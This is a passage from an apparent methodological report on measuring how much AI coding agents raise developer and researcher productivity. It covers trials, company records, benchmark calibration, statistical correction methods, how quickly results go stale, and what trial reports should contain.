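| Using only people who hadn't yet adopted as controls, by two methods | 1.14 and 1.18 times (neither significant at the 5% level) |
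| Main estimate, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.46 times |

The main estimate combines a jump in output of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a further gain as use accumulates. He and colleagues argue that the lowest estimates are too low because they treat a growing effect as a single step and attribute the company-wide rise of early 2026 to timing rather than AI. But the further gain is only a correlation, since developers who ship more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written code. AI probably raised output at this company, but any figure from 1.1 to 1.5 times would be defensible.

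If the gain grows because people practise, an old estimate becomes too low even when the model stays the same. If it grows because models improve, the estimate needs updating after each major release. Demirer and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the gain among the first Claude Code users rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 appeared, while the gain from autocomplete didn't grow during a period when its model stayed the same. But there is also less to learn about autocomplete than about agents, which could explain the lack of growth. The researchers couldn't separate the two causes. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month in which they counted no model launch, they found one as large as those after real releases.

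Most of the extra work fell on reviewers. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Automated review may not ease the load on reviewers everywhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey at a large multinational company that found no link between adopting AI review and having less difficulty keeping up.

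The three main studies measured different things, so their results don't have to match.

| Study | What adopted AI | Comparison | Pull requests | Further towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | Firms | Firms that adopted later or not at all | +23% | Finished tickets: no significant change |
| Demirer and colleagues | Individual developers | Similar developers a year earlier | +65% | Releases: +20% |
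| He and colleagues | Developers at one company | Colleagues in the same month | +46% | Not measured |

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This figure has no comparison group. Kwa assumes that AI caused the whole increase and asks how it would affect the total output of researchers, who also have to think, write and run experiments.

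His simplest model is

$$U = M^{\beta},$$

where $M$ is the increase in code, $\beta$ is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and $U$ is the factor by which their total output rises if AI doesn't help with anything else. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $U$ is 2.83.

This model assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, but Kwa found that trying other degrees hardly changed the answer. If code is a poor substitute for other work, an eightfold increase requires AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and researchers use the time they save for other things. If code is a good substitute, coding only needs to be 4.8 times as fast, because researchers spend most of their day on it. The total gain is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

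However, the result is stable partly because the assumed rise in code output happens to be 8-fold. With a 20-fold rise, the same two cases would give 3.4 and 6.0. Even with an 8-fold rise, other assumptions make a large difference.

| Assumption | Increase in researchers' total output |
|---|---|
| Half of the time went to coding, and new code is as useful as old | 2.8 times |
| A quarter of the time went to coding | 1.7 times |
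| Three-quarters of the time went to coding | 4.8 times |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 2.1 times |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 times |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 times |

The figure of 2.5 times as much useful code comes from Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's developer trials. In a comment that Kwa published with his model, Rush agreed that a twofold gain for a researcher was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. He argued that most of the increase disappears if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. He also questioned which people the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average can change when occasional contributors come or go.

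Kwa partly addresses this in his article by noting that code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and 5.8 times a quarter later. He doubts that the newer model was so much wordier than the last as to explain the jump. This is a reasonable argument about length, but it doesn't show that the extra code was useful. Anthropic could help settle that question by having people judge a random sample of old and new changes without knowing their dates.

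Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall progress. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one formula he cites, a 2.83-fold gain for researchers would make research 1.77 times as fast.

### How the records change meaning

A count can track a trend only if what it counts stays the same. Lines of code are the least reliable count. In METR's first trial, according to Kwa, ten developers who had some tasks where AI was allowed and some where it wasn't wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task on those that allowed it (a 95% interval). Each new model may write longer or shorter code than the last, so a correction from 2025 can't simply be reused.

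Once a company sets a target, people can meet it by splitting one change into several pull requests. The researchers looked for this but found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. The rise in output followed each developer's adoption of AI, not the announcement of the target, and longer working hours could explain at most a fifth of it. These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely to be the main cause, but longer pull requests could reflect wordier code. The researchers had no tickets or release records to check what the extra code achieved.

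When an engineer runs several agents in parallel, work on different pull requests can overlap, which makes timings in the records as hard to interpret as self-reported hours. Output per person can still be a fair measure of what gets done, but it no longer indicates how long a person needs for a given change.

A merged pull request also no longer means the same thing. At the company with the target, the share of merged pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that figure wouldn't show slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. A team that tracks merged pull requests should also track review coverage, finished tickets and reported faults, and shouldn't set a target for any of them.

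### When almost everyone has adopted

Infobae reports that 95% of the 718 firms in Chen and Stratton's data had adopted agents by the end of the period, which leaves about 36 as possible controls. Firms that still have no agents after so long may work under strict security rules or be short of money, so they are less and less likely to show how the others would have performed without agents.

Some of the remaining developers classed as non-users do use AI. He and colleagues found 113 developers with no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, but 36 of them had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. If a third of a control group gains as much from AI as the adopters do, a true effect of 30% appears as 20%. When the researchers moved the 36 to the adopter group and corrected other adoption dates, their estimate of the effect rose from 1.42 times to 1.51 times.

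Using controls from a year earlier, as Demirer and colleagues did, only postpones the problem. Someone who adopts an agent in 2027 would have a control from 2026, when agents were already common. Controls from 2024 would avoid that, but much else about software work will have changed over those three years. Adopters in 2027 will also be unusually late, so their gains may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

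Work records can measure the effect of agents compared with no agents only while some firms have yet to adopt them, and among software firms that period is nearly over. Estimates from the years when firms were still adopting agents remain valid for those years. Researchers can extend the old series, but without controls they can't tell how much of any further rise in output comes from AI.

The method can still measure the effect of switching to a new product, as long as firms switch at different times. For example, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dated adoption in open-source projects from the first pull request that an agent wrote, and compared those projects with matched ones. The result is relative to whatever tools the matched projects have, which may already include AI. A new model inside an existing product is harder to study, because every subscriber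 can usually get it at the same time. Unless a company delays it for some randomly chosen teams, the records won't show what would have happened without the release.

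## Calibrating benchmarks and other cheap measures against occasional trials

A trial can isolate AI's effect when work records no longer can, but running one after every release would be too expensive. Calibration makes each trial useful for longer. Researchers measure AI's effect in a trial and with a cheaper measure, called a proxy, at the same time. They learn how the two results relate and use that relation to interpret the proxy until the next trial. The proxy could be a benchmark score, a set of ratings of AI output, or a model's estimate of how long a task takes.

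### The procedure

1. Run a trial with fixed model snapshots. Within the same few weeks, run the proxy on the same snapshots, with the same settings and the same kinds of task.
2. Fit the relation between the proxy and the measured effect.
3. When a new model comes out, run only the proxy and convert the result into a predicted effect, with a range.
4. Publish the prediction before the next trial starts. Afterwards, compare it with the result, add the new pair to the data and fit the relation again.

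A public leaderboard score is unsuitable for step 1 because whoever produced it may have given the model more time to reason than it had in the trial, or used a different agent program. Publishing the prediction in advance matters because researchers who already know the result can nearly always find a proxy that fits it.

The prediction should also be more accurate than assuming that the effect is the same as in the last trial or that it follows the trend by date. If the date predicts the effect just as well, the benchmark adds nothing. With one trial a year, it would take many years to learn whether the predictions are any good. Researchers can learn faster by making a separate prediction for each type of task, such as bug fixes, new features and documentation.

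### Two or three trials are not enough

Suppose a benchmark score rose by 10 points between the tools in METR's first developer trial and those in its second. On the log scale, a straight line through the two completion-time ratios, 1.19 and then 0.82 for the returning developers, predicts 0.57 after another 10 points, or a 43% cut in completion time. But extending the line magnifies the chance error in both trials. The prediction is twice the second result minus the first, so its standard error is

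$$\sqrt{4 \times 0.144^2 + 0.079^2} \approx 0.30,$$

and the 95% interval runs from a 68% cut to a 2% increase. Even this assumes that the line is straight and that better tools caused the whole change.

With only two trials, any measure that rose between them fits the results perfectly. A third trial allows only a very weak test. If the scatter around the line has to be estimated from the same three points, the 95% interval for the line's slope extends 12.7 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96. A measure unrelated to the effect will still put three models in the right order one time in six. If researchers try six such measures, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one gets the order right.

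Getting more pairs from each trial is better. A trial that randomly assigned four model snapshots across five kinds of work would give 20 pairs, all from the same few months, so a general trend over time couldn't produce the relation. METR's fixed-task pilot could supply one such comparison. The 20 pairs wouldn't be independent, since each model appears in five of them, so a fair test would leave out every result for the newest model, fit the relation to the others, and check how well it predicts the results left out.

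### How benchmarks compare with real work so far

No published study seems to have calibrated a benchmark against field trials over several generations of models and then used it to predict the results of the next trial. The closest studies compare benchmarks with company records or staff judgement.

Several of them use METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the human completion time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

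In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the 80% horizons implied by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index with figures from inside two AI companies. The 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He uses a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the index. The companies' figures put the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the index were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, but the gap would still be more than threefold.

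If the gap were constant, one could correct for it by dividing by 33. Naam argues that it is widening, which would make any fixed conversion too optimistic within months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that this depends on the chosen success rate. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. If the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, these four figures imply the following.

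| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| One in three | 1.7 hours | 6.3 hours | 3.7 times |

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, Epoch AI estimates that its index grows by 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4. At five points per doubling, that is a three- to fourfold increase over seven months. So the index kept pace with the length of the longest tasks that agents sometimes complete, but grew much faster than the length of the longest tasks they complete reliably. The 80% row is well outside the range of OpenAI's figures and is based on two data points a month, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact minutes. A team that wants to predict time saved should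 still decide early which success rate matters to its users, because someone who must check everything anyway may gain from an agent that succeeds half the time.

Company records aren't a fixed standard either. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff chose harder tasks of the same length, the agents improved more than the records show.

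*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest index scores. This is a useful warning about the index, but it can't be used to calibrate the index because all six models simply failed. To calibrate it, the staff would need to grade the work or record how long they took to bring it up to standard.

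People already draw large conclusions from benchmark indexes that haven't been calibrated against trials. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about twofold, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. A trial wouldn't measure a company's rate of progress, but it could show whether a given rise in the index still corresponds to as much time saved for researchers as it did a year ago.

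### Proxies go out of date too

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they can all do its hardest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

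Noise like this also distorts a calibration. Random error in the proxy spreads the scores out without changing the matching field results, so the fitted line is too flat. If half of the variation in the scores is noise, the slope will be about half what it should be, and the researchers will underestimate how much field results improve with a real improvement in the score.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at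 tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The new tasks respond to a long-standing objection. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* builds on METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differ from real work: a program can score them all, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. Including tasks that require judgement should bring the proxy closer to a field result. But a task that every model fails can't distinguish between them, so the evaluation-design task will be little use for calibration until some models produce designs worth using.

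Changing the tasks also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. A 12-hour horizon on the new suite may not mean the same as 12 hours on the old one, and the earlier field results were paired with scores from the old suite. Researchers can convert one scale to the other by running both suites on several models of different strength, provided they can still get the old model snapshots.

Some errors in a proxy do no damage. Suppose a trial's effect on log completion time follows $a + b \ln H$, where $H$ is the horizon, and every horizon is wrong by the same factor $k$. Then

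$$a + b \ln (kH) = (a + b \ln k) + b \ln H,$$

and the fitted constant absorbs the mistake. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The time the horizon takes to double moved by less than 10% in every version. That is reassuring for a calibration, which depends on changes. The exception would be an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used stronger programmers for harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are.

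The relation may also not be linear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If time saved follows difficulty, a line fitted to models in the 3-to-30-minute range will underestimate the gain from going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

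### Paying workers to rate the output

Researchers can pay people who know a job to judge what AI produces, instead of scoring it automatically or timing people at work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, are doing this on a large scale at MIT. They started from the task descriptions in O*NET, used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and wrote two concrete examples of each. Five of the study's more than 40 models answered each example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 means that the answer is just good enough to use without edits.

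The preliminary results come from more than 17,000 ratings. About 60% of the answers scored 7 or higher, and the share ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Assuming each rating took ten minutes and raters earned $40 an hour, 17,000 ratings would cost about $113,000. Collecting 500 ratings of a single new model would cost about $3,300, which is hardly enough to start a trial.

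Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. From 60%, a tenfold increase in length lowered the acceptance rate by about 7.6 points. This makes it risky to convert the ratings into a time horizon. In the fitted curve, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.093, or about 2.3 percentage points when success is near 50%. If next year's raters are 2.3 points more generous, the 50% horizon will appear to double. The acceptance rate itself is much safer for calibration. On tasks of three to four hours, it rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Expressed as a horizon, the same improvement is an increase from three or four hours to a week.

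The study also found that newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. A team that wants several models in one trial should therefore choose older snapshots over small current models, since a small new model isn't a good substitute for last year's best. The slope of success rate against task length also differed between fields, and in most job families the relation wasn't statistically significant, so a calibration learned from programmers probably won't transfer to lawyers.

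These ratings don't measure how much time an answer saves the user. Nobody timed the raters doing the job with the answer in hand, and an answer rated 6, which needs minor edits, might save nearly as much time as one rated 7. The level of the acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), a short announcement of the study, mentions other research in which AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Only a trial can show how much time users save when 60% of answers are acceptable.

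### Correcting predictions with a few measured tasks

A trial of 200 tasks gives 200 pairs of predicted and measured times if each task is treated separately, but only a handful of pairs if results are averaged for each model. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses the task-level pairs.

Suppose a team has a large pool of tasks and a predictor, such as a language model that reads a task's description and guesses how long it will take. The team collects predictions for $N$ tasks from the pool, and both predictions and measured times for another $n$, which it draws at random. It then estimates the average time as

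$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the prediction, $\tilde X_j$ and $X_i$ are the descriptions of the unmeasured and measured tasks, and $Y_i$ is a measured time. The average prediction is precise, because $N$ is large, but it may be wrong. The average error on the measured tasks shows how wrong it is, and adding that error removes the bias. The standard error is

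$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the spread of the predictions and $\sigma_e$ the spread of their errors.

For example, 100 measured tasks whose log times have a standard deviation of 1.0 give a standard error of 0.10 on their own. Now add 5,000 predictions with a variance of 0.75, and suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error becomes

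$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75}{5{,}000} + \frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

as low as about 380 measured tasks would give. More predictions would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would make the 100 tasks worth only 400, because the error term still rests on 100 measurements.

A better predictor helps far more. The one in this example is very good, with a correlation of 0.87 between its predictions and the real times. Only the correlation varies in the table, which assumes 100 measured tasks and 5,000 predictions throughout.

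| Correlation between predicted and measured time | Standard error | Equivalent number of measured tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87, as in the example | 0.051 | 380 |
| 0.60, about as good as the forecasts in METR's first trial | 0.080 | 155 |
| 0.46, Claude's guesses from ticket descriptions in Anthropic's test | 0.089 | 126 |

A poor predictor can make the estimate less precise than using no predictions. For example, if the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error would be 0.12, which is larger than without predictions. Analysts can avoid this by multiplying every prediction by a weight that is estimated from the data and falls towards zero when the predictions are useless.

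METR's trials already captured much of this benefit by adjusting for developers' forecasts. To improve on this, an AI predictor would need information about the tasks that the developers didn't have. Another advantage of the pool is that the result describes all the tasks in it, provided the measured tasks are a random draw. Suppose the predictor estimates that tasks take 100 minutes without AI, but the ones developers are willing to submit take 80. If the 40% they withhold do take 100, the true average is 88 minutes, but the method will give 80.

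### Each condition needs its own correction

Because people do each task either with AI or without it, the method can't correct predictions of AI's effect on a single task. Researchers have to estimate the average time in each condition separately and then compare the two.

Suppose the predictor expects tasks to take an average of 100 minutes without AI and 50 with it, a saving of 50%. The measured tasks take an average of 20 minutes less than predicted without AI and 10 minutes more than predicted with it, so the corrected averages are 80 and 60 minutes, and the saving is 25%. Tasks done with AI are easy to get, but measuring only those and relying on the predictor for the rest would give 100 and 60 minutes, overstating the saving as 40%.

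If each condition has 100 measured tasks and 5,000 predictions, and the errors are as small as in the earlier example, the difference between the two log averages has a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.14 from the measured tasks alone.

METR proposed checking its transcript method by comparing the time savings factor with the uplift in a randomised trial, but it doesn't seem to have done this. A trial could also test the model's estimates of how long tasks take without AI, because the tasks assigned to be done without AI show the real times. But those tasks have no AI transcript for the model to read, so it would have to base its estimates on something that exists in both conditions, such as the task description or the finished code.

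Finished code is a risky input for the model's estimates. For one METR employee, the number of lines committed in a day explained about 46% of the variation in those estimates. This may be reasonable, since bigger jobs need more code. But if AI writes 50 lines where a person would write 30, the model may overestimate the work done, and a correction learned from handwritten code won't remove that error. The task description is safer because it is written before the random draw, though it contains less information.

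Each new model still needs new measurements, but these may not require a new group working without AI if the tasks and people's skill at working by hand stay much the same. A team could then correct its predictions for people working with AI after each release, and measure people working without AI less often.

### Predicting the outcome of a trial before it is over

Some outcomes take too long to wait for. A developer can produce a first version of a change in an hour, but reviewing it and fixing faults that turn up later may take months. Economists have the same problem when they want to know how job training affects earnings ten years later. They address this with a surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from early ones.

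For AI, researchers would start with an old trial that followed tasks to the end, and learn the average final outcome $Y$ for each value of an early measurement $S$:

$$h(s) = \mathrm{E}[Y \mid S = s].$$

They would then run a short trial of a new agent, still assigning tools to people at random, and record only $S$. They would estimate the effect as the average of $h(S)$ in the group with the new agent minus the average in the comparison group.

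The index is right only if the tool affects $Y$ only through the early measurement $S$, and if the relation between $S$ and $Y$ is the same in the new trial as in the old one.

Suppose review and repairs added 60 minutes to every task in the old trial, whatever tool people used. In the short trial, people take 100 minutes with the old agent and 40 minutes with a new one to get a first version that passes the tests. The index predicts totals of 160 and 100 minutes, a cut of 38%. But if the new agent writes much longer code, which takes 90 minutes to review and repair, the true totals are 160 and 130 minutes, a cut of only 19%. Measuring only the time to a first passing version misses the extra 30 minutes of review and repair.

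Now suppose the new agent's code isn't longer than the old one's, but everyone in the short trial also has a code-reviewing agent that didn't exist when the old trial ran. Review and repairs now take 20 minutes in both groups. The true totals are 120 and 60 minutes, a cut of 50%. The old relation no longer holds for either group, and the index underestimates the cut.

Researchers can test the first assumption on the old trial by checking whether the assigned tool still predicts the final outcome among tasks with the same early result. Passing shows only that the assumption held for the old tools. A benchmark score would be unlikely to pass, because two models with the same score would have to save people the same amount of time even if one answered in ten seconds and the other in ten minutes.

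A team can't test whether its predictions hold in the new trial without some new final outcomes. It could follow a random tenth of the tasks in each group through review and repairs, and use the average prediction error to correct the predictions for the rest. It would get a provisional answer after a few weeks and a corrected one a few months later, possibly after the next model has come out.

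## Deciding when a result is too old, and how to report its date

Proxies can extend the life of a trial's result, but eventually someone has to decide that the result no longer describes current tools. A simple rule is to treat it as stale once AI's effect has probably drifted by more than the result's own margin of error:

$$\text{shelf life} = \frac{\text{margin of error}}{\text{drift per month}}.$$

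Before that point, the drift is smaller than the uncertainty readers already had to accept. The rule applies to results that people use as a guide to current tools, since a result about one model snapshot remains true of that snapshot.

### The shelf life of METR's first result

The estimates that METR published for its two developer trials allow a rough calculation.

1. For the original group, completion time changed by +19% with AI, and for the ten who returned it changed by −18%. On the log scale, that is a drop from 0.174 to −0.198, or 0.37.
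2. The middle of the data collection was about mid-April 2025 for the first trial and mid-November for the repeat. A drop of 0.37 over seven months is about 0.05 a month.
3. The first trial's margin of error was 1.96 × 0.079, or about 0.155.
4. Dividing 0.155 by the monthly drift gives a shelf life of about three months.

Counting from mid-April, the result went stale in mid-July 2025, the same month that METR published it.

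Three months is a very rough figure, because both trials had wide intervals and selection probably biased the repeat trial. The table shows how much the answer depends on the drift.

| Assumption about the drift | Drift per month | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers, central estimates | 0.053 | 2.9 months |
| Smallest drop within the 95% interval | 0.007 | 21 months |
| Largest drop within the 95% interval | 0.099 | 1.6 months |
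| Selection hid part of the saving, and the true change was −30% | 0.076 | 2.0 months |
| New developers' −4% used in place of −18% | 0.031 | 5.0 months |

The calculation also assumes steady drift, but new models and tools are released at intervals. A result could stay accurate for four months and then become outdated within a week of a major release.

The rule has an odd consequence, which is that a more precise trial goes stale sooner. A trial of 1,090 tasks would have a margin of about 0.074 and last about six weeks. It isn't worse than a small trial, but its extra precision soon stops mattering. If drift is $d$ per month, the typical error of a result that is $t$ months old is about

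$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + (d\,t)^2}.$$

For a new result, this is 0.08 with 240 tasks and 0.04 with 1,090. After six months at 0.053 a month, it is 0.33 for the smaller trial and 0.32 for the larger one. At $50 an hour, participants' pay would come to $24,000 for the smaller trial and $109,000 for the larger. A team that wants a current figure all year would therefore do better with four small trials than one large one, but only if it can reuse its panel and analysis code. Otherwise it would pay the fixed costs four times.

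### When to run another trial

Few teams can afford a trial every three months. A more realistic plan is to collect cheap measures all the time and run a trial when one of three things happens.

The first reason to run a new trial is that the cheap measures have moved past a threshold the team set in advance. The last trial's margin of error is a sensible threshold. If that trial found a change of −20%, with a margin of 0.155 on the log scale, the team would run another when its calibrated proxy predicted a change outside the range −31% to −7%. Cheap measures are noisy, so the team should also decide how many readings past the threshold it needs. If each monthly reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that to about 3% but delays the new trial by a month.

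A new way of working should also prompt a new trial, even if the proxy hasn't moved, because the old relation between the proxy and the field result may no longer hold. When developers in METR's repeat trial began running several agents at once, even their recorded hours stopped measuring the same thing. CGD argues similarly that researchers running trials in developing countries may be able to allow for predictable changes, such as falling prices for the same capability, but that a trial designed before models could speak would be of little use in judging a service people use by voice. A team could ask its panel one question a month about how they work and set a threshold for that too, such as a quarter of them using agents in a way the last trial didn't cover.

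The remaining reason is that a decision depends on the answer. In that case, the team should compare the cost of the trial with the value of a better decision.

Suppose a company pays 100 developers $150,000 a year each, or $15 million in total. An agent would cost $1.5 million a year, so it pays for itself if it saves 10% of their time. The last trial is old, and the managers think the agent is equally likely to save 20% or 4%. Over the year, the company would gain $1.5 million if the agent saves 20% and lose $0.9 million if it saves 4%. That is an average gain of $0.3 million, so without a new trial the company should buy the agent.

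A trial of 240 tasks would point to the right one of these two figures about 87% of the time. If the company buys only when the trial points to 20%, its expected gain is

$$0.5 \times 0.87 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 0.13 \times 0.9 \approx 0.59 \text{ million dollars}.$$

That is about $290,000 more than buying without a trial. If the trial costs $72,000 in participants' pay and $100,000 in staff time, it is worth running.

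Two changes would each reverse this. If the results took six months and the company paid for the agent in the meantime, the trial could improve the decision only for the second half of the year. It would add about $147,000, less than it costs. If the agent cost $450,000 a year instead of $1.5 million, the company should buy it in either case, so a trial would be worth nothing for this decision.

### What a report needs to contain

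On 5 January 2026, Fortune published Rogelberg (2026), *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, whose headline continues "But in one experiment, their tasks took 20% longer". The headline gives no date for the experiment or its tools. By the rule of thumb, the result had been stale for almost six months, and METR was five months into its repeat. METR had put "Early-2025 AI" in the title of its paper, which is a good habit because more people see a paper's title than its methods section.

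Two sets of recommendations cover much of what later readers need. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. Those that help most in judging a result's age require researchers to:

- name the population, the AI tool and the comparison in the title
- register the plan in advance and report every departure from it
- measure participants' experience with AI before the random draw
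- record whether people used the tool they were assigned
- give effects in their original units with 95% intervals
- show how many people took part at each stage
- say where the findings should not be extrapolated
- deposit the data and analysis code where others can use them.

The framework also ranks studies by how far outsiders can check them. At the lowest level, researchers only disclose what they did. At the next, they share their data and materials. Above that, an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and the code runs. At the top level, others repeat the analysis, try different methods or collect new data. The paper cites a large project in the social sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate.

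Sharing data matters more for an AI trial than for most experiments, because nobody can repeat the trial once the provider has retired the model. With the data, outsiders can still check the analysis. TFD's reanalysis of METR's repeat trial appeared within three weeks of METR's report.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers chemistry and biology benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. It requires a report to give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to get the best performance from the model, the number of runs and the uncertainty. If the test compared the model with people, the report should describe who they were and how the researchers recruited them.

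STREAM also requires authors to state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and to predict how models will perform in the near future. Both requirements would be useful in any field trial, and a trial report could meet them in one sentence: "We expect the saving to stay between 10% and 30% until March, and would withdraw this estimate if most of our participants switched to a new kind of tool."

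Neither framework is proven. McCaslin and colleagues address only the quality of reporting, so a well-reported test can still be a bad one. Nobody has checked whether following the 33 guidelines makes trials better, and their authors acknowledge that smaller teams may struggle with the work. A team that can't manage the full list should at least report the following.

| Field | What a later reader needs |
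|---|---|
| Model and tools | Exact versions and settings, with the date of every change during the trial |
| Dates | The first and last day of data collection, as well as the publication date |
| Participants' experience | Hours spent with this kind of tool before the trial |
| Comparison | What the control group could use, including any AI |
| Refusals | How many people the researchers invited, how many declined and why, and the pay on offer |
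| Withheld and abandoned tasks | Their number and forecast length, with abandoned tasks listed by condition |
| Raw data | The time, forecast and condition for every task, plus the analysis code |
| Expected life | A forecast for the next few months and the conditions for withdrawing the result |

Participants' experience with AI needs careful reporting because people learn quickly. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI today, but could succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Self-reports of experience can also be wrong. One developer in METR's first trial corrected his self-report only after publication.

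Withheld tasks need their own row because the usual flow diagram counts people. A trial that randomly assigns tasks can keep every participant and still lose the tasks where AI matters most.

Researchers could also publish sooner. CGD proposes a registry where they would post interim and final results before writing a paper. They would report which models they used and how many tokens (the units of text that models process). The registry would also list pilots that never led to a trial, and prizes would encourage researchers to report them.

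### Safety thresholds that depend on acceleration

The age of a result matters a great deal when an AI company uses it to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a dramatic acceleration of AI research, meaning roughly a doubling of the pace of progress.

Since progress also depends on computing power, doubling progress requires more than doubling researchers' output. The formula Kwa cites amounts to multiplying progress by the gain in researchers' output raised to the power of about 0.55, so researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double progress.

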